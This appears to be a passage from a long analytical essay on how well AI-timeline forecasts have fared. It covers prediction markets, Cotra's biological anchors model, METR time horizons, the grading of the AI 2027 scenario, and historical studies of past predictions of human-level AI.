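One difficulty is the requirement for formal publication. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and when 17 people had answered, their median forecast was December 2035. Another difficulty is judging whether the AI worked independently. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* allows people to design and prompt the model but not to add any new mathematical insight. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together, and TechSpot reports that researchers passed ideas between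 groups of agents. A strict judge could answer "no" for that reason alone. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires only that AI be the main solver.

Real-money markets had stricter rules, but the rules were no clearer. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* pays only if the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize for "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI says it established statements C and D of the official problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Both statements are that smooth solutions can break down, so the result is both a positive proof of C and a disproof of the smoothness that most people associate with the problem. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, although under the market's rules an award counts even if the winner declines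 the money.

| Question | Forecast before September 2026 | How the Navier–Stokes proof counts |
|---|---|---|
| isinlor: AI solves the next problem | 38% | Probably yes, if human help is no bar |
| Metaculus: independent AI, peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 | Not until a journal publishes it, and perhaps not then |
| Manifold: AI before 2030, no human insight | 31% | Disputable |
| Manifold: AI as main solver before 2032 | 35% | Probably yes, once a journal publishes it |
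| Solflare: Clay awards a prize before 2030 | 38% | Possible from late 2028, if the proof is not a "disproof" |

A sixth market, Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, had the right problem and the right year but the wrong team. In March 2026, traders put the chance at 13 percent. OpenAI solved the problem first, so a trader who expected a solution soon could still lose by betting yes.

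### Bets that take decades to pay

Interest rates can distort prices in long-running prediction markets. Suppose traders are betting on whether AGI will exist in ten years, and savings earn 4 percent a year. A dollar received in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so even a trader certain of "no" won't pay more than 68 cents for a "no" share that pays out a dollar. The price of "yes" can then stay at 32 percent even if every trader is certain that AGI won't arrive by then. A site can reduce this distortion by paying interest on open bets.

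Interest rates do not explain every bad price. In June 2026, the price on the Solflare market implied a 13 percent chance that the Clay Mathematics Institute would award a Millennium Prize before 2028. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require a two-year wait after publication, so an award before 2028 needed a paper from 2025 or earlier. A bet against an award would have cost 87 cents and returned a dollar in about 18 months, a gain of 15 percent. Either traders had not read the rules or too few of them cared enough to correct the price.

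Struct's market *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* shows $50,000 of trading by 228 people. By comparison, a bet on whether Elon Musk would post between 220 and 239 times in one week of June 2026 drew $1.3 million, and The Information reports nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model.

According to the same article, Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI within the following year. These odds measure the chance of a company statement, which is different from the chance that AGI will arrive. Greg Brockman's remark that "for me personally" AGI had arrived also makes it unclear what would count as an announcement.

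Anyone who wins a bet that AGI will arrive is paid in a world that has AGI, where a few hundred dollars may matter much less. Metaculus users have no stake to lose, but the stronger question is due to close on 24 December 2199, so a user who expects a late arrival may never see a score. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who answer also seem unusually interested in AI. Manifold's copy of the stronger question had 23 traders and an average date of 2036. Very late forecasts can make an average later than a median, so the difference from Metaculus need not be a real disagreement.

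### Faster than surveys, but at what

Forecasting platforms update sooner than surveys. Between 4 September and late October 2026, the median forecast on the stronger Metaculus question moved 27 months earlier, while the newest published AI Impacts survey forecasts were three years old. Prediction markets can also be ahead of experts on short-term questions. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that in June 2025 traders gave a 58 percent chance of American strikes on Iran that week, while many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea.

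The Metaculus crowd was slower to update than attentive individuals. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked well-known forecasters and found that everyone who revised their AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The Metaculus median moved later, from September 2032 in March to February 2033 in June. It was still there in early September, after AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture and solved the Jacobian conjecture. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, since people may be more likely to publish a revision when it is dramatic.

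By a rough check, the crowd's forecast didn't swing more than good use of evidence would allow. When a forecaster uses evidence well, the squared moves in the expected date should add up, on average, to the fall in the forecast's variance. In February 2025 the middle half of the crowd's probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and by late October 2026 it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. If the curves were bell-shaped, their variance fell by about 33 (in years squared). The squared moves between the dates in the table add up to about 16, which is less than that fall. The check is rough because the real curves are lopsided and the table misses any swings between its dates.

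It is more worrying that the crowd reacted to a proof about fluids. A useful update follows news about the conditions that are still open, and such a proof is very weak evidence about whether a robot can build a model car. One could reasonably argue that if AI can do research, it may soon speed up robotics too, but anyone who believed that had good reason to update in the spring. The median stayed put through months of such results and then jumped after the most famous one, which looks more like a response to headlines than to that argument.

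Platform users also read other forecasts. In December, the key factors listed on the Metaculus page for the stronger question included a November post in which the AI Futures Project said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. If users move their dates because of that post, they are repeating the forecast of the project's model, and the Metaculus median is no longer independent evidence that the model is right.

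## Forecasts from models and measured trends

Several models, including the AI Futures Project's, calculate a date for general AI from quantities such as the price of computing or the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Their builders publish their assumptions, so a later reader can see which number was wrong. The best-known early model pointed to about 2050, which now looks too late. A scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred.

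### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft of the biological anchors model in 2020. It forecasts "transformative AI", which Cotra defined as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. As Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, the model treats computing power as the main bottleneck, so it estimates when a developer could afford to train a large enough system.

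Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. She then used six analogies, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train something comparable. The lowest anchor is a human lifetime, which comes to about 10^24 operations over the roughly billion seconds a person has lived by age 32. The highest is evolution, which counts all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems, about 10^41 operations. One anchor uses the size of the human genome. The other three assume an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as the brain that needs as many training examples as existing ones do. These three differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years.

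She spread 90 percent of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. This gave a range of possible requirements.

The second half of the model projects how much computation a developer could afford by multiplying three trends: operations per dollar, the efficiency of algorithms, and the most that anyone would spend on one training run. The probability for a given year is the share of the possible requirements that a developer could afford that year. It was about 46 percent for 2050, which Cotra also gave as her own median.

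Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2020 the required training run was 10 billion times larger than anyone could afford, and that each of the three trends doubled every two and a half years. Together they would multiply the affordable computation by eight every two and a half years, or by ten about every 2.8 years, and close the gap in about 28 years.

| Change to the example | Year the gap closes |
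|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Requirement ten times larger | 2050 |
| Requirement ten times smaller | 2045 |
| Efficiency doubles every 8 months, not every 30 | 2034 |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computation therefore moves the date by less than three years, while an error in a growth rate compounds every year. The choice of anchor can matter even more, because the estimates based on evolution and on a single lifetime are 17 powers of ten apart, or 47 years at this pace. Spending can't keep doubling forever, and if it stopped growing, each further tenfold increase in computation would take about four years.

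### Which inputs were too slow

In 2022, two years after her first forecast, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had somewhat lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. AI Prophecy Index, a website that profiles forecasters, also lists GPT-3 and new evidence on scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes with larger models, as reasons for the change.

The clearest error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated that it had doubled about every eight months for language models. The last row of the table shows the effect a difference of that size can have.

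The requirement may also have been too high. Of the three neural-network anchors, Cotra gave the most weight to the two in which the system waits longest for feedback. A language model gets feedback on every word during its basic training, which is close to the shortest wait. Systems that began this way now complete tasks that take people days, though this evidence is imperfect because developers have since added training on longer tasks.

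By Cotra's original definition, the 2050 date has not failed, since the world economy is not growing at 20 percent a year. Someone could accept every AI result of 2026 and still think 2050 is about right for growth that fast. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* concedes most of the specific criticisms but defends the model for the limits it sets. An official could have used it that way in 2020, because roughly even odds within thirty years were enough to cast doubt on Boden's "certainly not in our foreseeable future", whatever the exact date.

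### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The measure compares AI systems directly with people at work, so it doesn't need an analogy with the brain.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes an average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can take the form

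p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A system with a long horizon at 50 percent reliability can still do very unreliable work. For example, a hypothetical system might have a horizon of eight hours at 50 percent reliability and one hour at 80 percent. If the same curve held at higher reliability, its horizon at 99 percent would be 29 seconds. That figure is only an illustration, since METR publishes no 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

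The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

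METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

### The 2025 trend against the 2026 results

In early 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached roughly six and a half hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

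If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled a little over five times in 19 months, which matches the doubling time of 3.6 months. On the original trend, it would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028. METR's 2025 extrapolation correctly predicted that growth would stay exponential, but its date was about 18 months too late.

Cotra knew the trend well and adjusted for its recent speed, but her forecast was still too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated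 it*, Todd (2026) likewise found that his March 2025 figures for a "continuation of trend" were too slow.

These horizons are much less certain than they look on the chart. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November results used longer tasks, which may be why Astra's horizon was so far above the 12 hours that Huxiu had reported in September.

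METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. Plausible errors changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. If every human time is too long by the same proportion, all the horizons shift by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without more data.

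However, doublings of the time horizon need not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models made most of the easier gain before 2025, so it can't explain why the horizon has grown even faster since.

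### The AI 2027 scenario and its grade

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. The scenario is specific enough to grade early, and two of its authors did so in February 2026.

 

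Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 percent.

The multiplier is the actual speed of change divided by the speed predicted in the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and was predicted to reach $500 billion in June. It reached that figure by October, taking about six months instead of two, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent.

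Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped such results into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. They thought the figures from individual predictions were a worse guide, but the choice between the two approaches changes the grade by more than the July revision did.

The scenario's final acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At the graded pace of 65 percent, those 21 months become 32, which delays the acceleration to December 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. A further adjustment for slower growth in computing and staff moved the whole sequence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

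The exact figure is uncertain, partly because some of the outcomes are the authors' own estimates, above all of how much AI speeds up research. They later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and the AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grade too harsh. Because of a mistake in a graph, the result also depends on which trajectory is used for comparison. The 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory they meant to show, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one they printed.

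The later grades also use a different set of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent after dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Old predictions are a poor guide to current speed, but those dropped included the disappointing SWE-bench forecast, so the rise since February is not purely due to faster progress. Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their spreadsheet, but Sarma and colleagues have a point when they ask for independent testing of influential models.

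### The authors' dates through 2026

The team's main milestone for most of the year was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In November the team switched to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, defined by the same test for the company's researchers.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
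|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated Coder in 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman researcher likely in 2027 | The same |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change in Kokotajlo's forecast, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports the change in Lifland's. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The team had been unclear about this assumption before, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

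The November revision came from METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's combined test score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

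The team then kept the model but used only the simulated futures in which AI had produced that much acceleration, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a strange way to use a model that had just failed a test, and the team had not settled on why it failed. A simplified version of the same model gave July or September 2027, and the team's other simple extrapolations gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest influence on the revision was still METR's report, which covers one company. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's estimate of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

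### Too slow and too fast

The errors of Cotra's model and of *AI 2027* differ in size as well as direction. Progress ran at 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, which left it about three and a half months behind the scenario after ten months. Cotra moved her date by ten years. The comparison favors the scenario, because it had been out for less than a year and its hardest predictions, about AI taking over research, were for later dates.

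The forecasts also erred for different reasons. Cotra's projection of algorithmic progress was too slow from the start. The scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025 and predicted some benchmark results too early. If METR's estimate is right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario by November, while other measures were probably still behind it. A single multiplier hides this difference, and the scenario may not turn out to have been too fast.

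The newer models are just as sensitive to their inputs as Cotra's was. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He also estimated that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months and put full automation in May 2028. If the speed-up in August was 1.2 times instead, the date moves to May 2029. If it was 2 times but the gain doubles every three and a half months, the date moves to November 2027.

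### From measured tasks to general ability

Trends have been a good guide to the direction and rough speed of change in what they measure over a year or two. In the Persuasion Tournament, a simple trend rule beat the typical participant. Using a trend to forecast general AI also requires an assumption about what level on the scale would be enough to count as general AI.

For time horizons nobody knows that level. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, different answers lead to very different dates:

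| Horizon that would be enough | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | May 2029 | Late 2031 |

The measured tasks also have to resemble the work being forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often treat it as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR also rejects that reading. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. It also expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

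In its November update, METR tested this directly with tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

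Accurate short-run forecasts don't show whose arrival date to believe either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the AI Digest group's success in forecasting benchmarks would "naively indicate" that human-level machine intelligence is on track for 2030, the group's median date, but respondents with later dates did equally well.

METR's failed evaluations also count against the idea that AI could speed up its own development through checkable tasks alone, because AI research routinely involves designing good tests. The November forecasts for 2027 depend on models getting much better at this kind of judgement within about a year, and there is no long record of measurements to support extrapolating that improvement.

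## Studies that compare many forecasters after the event

Cotra's model underestimated the pace of AI progress and *AI 2027* has so far somewhat overestimated it, but two forecasts can't show which mistake is more common. Several writers have therefore collected many forecasts and checked them against what happened. Their conclusions differ, largely because they collected different sets of forecasts.

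### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Two researchers had assembled the database for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, by searching the literature back to 1950.

Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance. He did not adjust the date when a prediction concerned something short of human-level AI or well beyond it. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement because they can mean a deadline or a range.

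Predictions of when general AI would arrive clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones in that range. Armstrong and Sotala found that the graphs of expert and non-expert predictions were almost identical, and both looked much like the graph of 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

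Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. In the column for how each person reached a date, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean that the date was based on an expert's unexplained intuition. Armstrong and Sotala evidently read the label as "expert", and they accept the correction. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, ended up in both groups.

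Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, and this time the groups differed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates for the same groups, based on the 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey results and quick repeats by the same person.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
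|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians come from only 41 predictions, six of them from futurists and six from "others". On present evidence, 2033 looks like a better guess than 2101. But people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the AGI researchers' early dates may not reflect better knowledge.

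The resemblance to failed predictions is weak evidence too. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, so the failed group excludes all recent predictions of distant dates. Fifteen cases are also too few for the shape of a graph to mean much.

The paper's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has held up better. People can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. They argued that a forecast based on computing power is only as good as the argument that general AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often left this argument out. The 2026 proof suggests that a great deal of machine work can sometimes replace waiting for a human insight, though nobody yet knows how original that proof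 is.

### Is general AI always 20 years away?

This popular claim has two parts: that forecasters usually say about 20 years, and that the wait never gets shorter.

About 36 percent of the 95 predicted dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That is a large share for a ten-year range, but nearly two-thirds were outside it. In AI Impacts' cleaned-up version of the data, the median predicted wait was 30 years. In 2016 the White House cited the 95 predictions as mostly falling "in the next 20 years", which AI Impacts' version does not support.

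Older survey evidence doesn't fit the number either. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022.

The second part of the claim was fairly accurate until 2012. Forecasters before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years to the predicted date was only 0.13. The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions fit the claim especially closely. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, in 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years.

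Since then, the predicted wait for general AI has fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 in the AI Impacts surveys, and from about 50 years in 2020 to less than four in December 2026 on Metaculus's question about a stronger form of general AI. These forecasts may still prove wrong, but they no longer fit the claim that general AI is "always 20 years away".

Armstrong and Sotala found less support for a related joke, that people predict general AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

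Past failures are a good reason to distrust a precise date, but they don't justify adding another 20 years to it. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much wider ranges instead.

### What the older record can teach

Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources of famous early predictions and found that people often exaggerate them. The most quoted is AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's supposed remark in *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article was unreliable in other ways too, describing a laboratory robot as able to explore the moon by itself for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

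Muehlhauser also tries to soften Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, noting that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This defence is less convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are able to do all of them. Simon clearly predicted that machines would have that ability, and by 1980 they did not.

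Sceptics gave fewer dates. Most early AI papers include no prediction of how fast the field would progress, and the collection contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, when many researchers had become wary of such claims. John McCarthy, another pioneer, told a reporter in 1977 that general AI might take "five to 500 years". Forecasts with such a wide range rarely appear in lists of predictions, and even more rarely in lists of failed ones.

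The later forecasts came from a narrow range of people. Of the 65 in AI Impacts' version, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best early sceptic, argued that the AI techniques of the day would not produce human-level intelligence. He attached no date to this claim. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus among its five case studies, but five predictions chosen for their fame can't show how often sceptics are right.

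Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, widened the search to forecasts of ten years or more on any subject and commissioned a new study of them. He found it hard to learn much from these forecasts. Many were too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Most had no probabilities attached, and few could be compared with a simple rule such as extending the trend. As far as he could tell, the people who ran even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

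Better-designed tournaments existed, but most questions in the largest one ran for one to six months, so long-range forecasting may be better or worse than its reputation. Muehlhauser also noticed that writers list a few prescient forecasts if they think long-range forecasting is possible, or a few badly wrong ones if they think it is hopeless.

### Eighteen months to October 2026

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too early, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

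Todd began with his March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He added forecasts he had made as a LEAP panel member from August 2025, and compared some of them with other people's answers.

| Question | Forecast | Result, according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
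| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
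| AI solves a long-unsolved mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The 2054 date comes from the December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which was still unpublished in May 2026. Respondents in October 2023 had put the same kind of event in about 2050. Researchers' forecasts for mathematics had moved slightly later, less than two years before AI solved a Millennium problem.

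Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. First, after AI progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. Second, he treated equal point gains in scores as equal progress. On a trend that doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

His first mistake probably explains much of the table. If most forecasters were unsure whether the faster trend would last, their forecasts on several questions would all have been too low when it did, so the errors are closer to one surprise than to six independent ones.

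Timing also tilts the result. Four of the six rows include forecasts for the end of 2026, which had not arrived when Todd wrote. Suppose ten people guess in January what the record score will be on 31 December, and five guess too low and five too high. By October the record may have passed four of the low guesses, but none of the high guesses can fail until the year ends. Anyone who counts misses in October will find four people too slow and nobody too fast. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may yet turn out too high, as he acknowledges. Still, the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were so far off, so early, that timing can't explain them away. (The LiveCodeBench gap may be smaller than it looks, since the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33 percent for a leading model at about the same time.)

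The error would also have been smaller if the comparison had included as many questions about the economy as about mathematics. Most rows concern tests, mathematics or sales, where AI did unusually well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall finding. On the time-horizon question, the Forecasting Research Institute gives spring 2026 medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public, so superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than the other groups. Their poor record in the 2022 tournament supports Todd only on its AI questions, because the institute found no statistically significant difference between the groups across all subjects.

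Company leaders are even harder to compare with other forecasters. They were judged on what they had chosen to say in public, so they could avoid questions that looked risky, whereas panellists were given set questions and mostly couldn't avoid them.

The AI Digest survey about 2025 avoids the timing problem because its deadline has passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judged the survey's median forecasts to be mostly close to the actual outcomes. But the respondents expected fast progress, so their accuracy is compatible with Todd's view that more typical forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

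### Dates that came too early

Some well-known forecasts did fail because they expected too much too soon, but a few of them were more careful than their reputation.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, noting that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The advice was bad, since the country is now short of radiologists, but these figures don't settle Hinton's actual forecast that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021. Even if software does read scans better, hospitals may keep hiring radiologists for the rest of the job, or because better software leads doctors to order more scans.

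Elon Musk's forecasts grew more confident as they failed. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, rated this "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported the forecast without the "probably". In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come the next year "for sure". If "probably" means 70 percent, the first forecast's Brier penalty is 0.49. The second's will be 1, the maximum, unless superintelligence arrives in the last weeks of 2026.

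Company leaders' claims about 2025 also varied in strength. In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss, but a claim that something may happen can hardly be wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a bolder claim in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months.

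jessicata judged Amodei's claim false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, since a simple script can produce any number of them. A reader replied that lines were the natural measure and that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant economically useful code. The claim seems to have failed on any reading by September 2025. A year later AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, so Amodei was wrong about the date and roughly right about the direction, as Todd's rule for company leaders would suggest.

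It is too early to count other forecasts because their deadlines have not passed. Gizmodo quotes Amodei as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

### How the choice of claims decides the result

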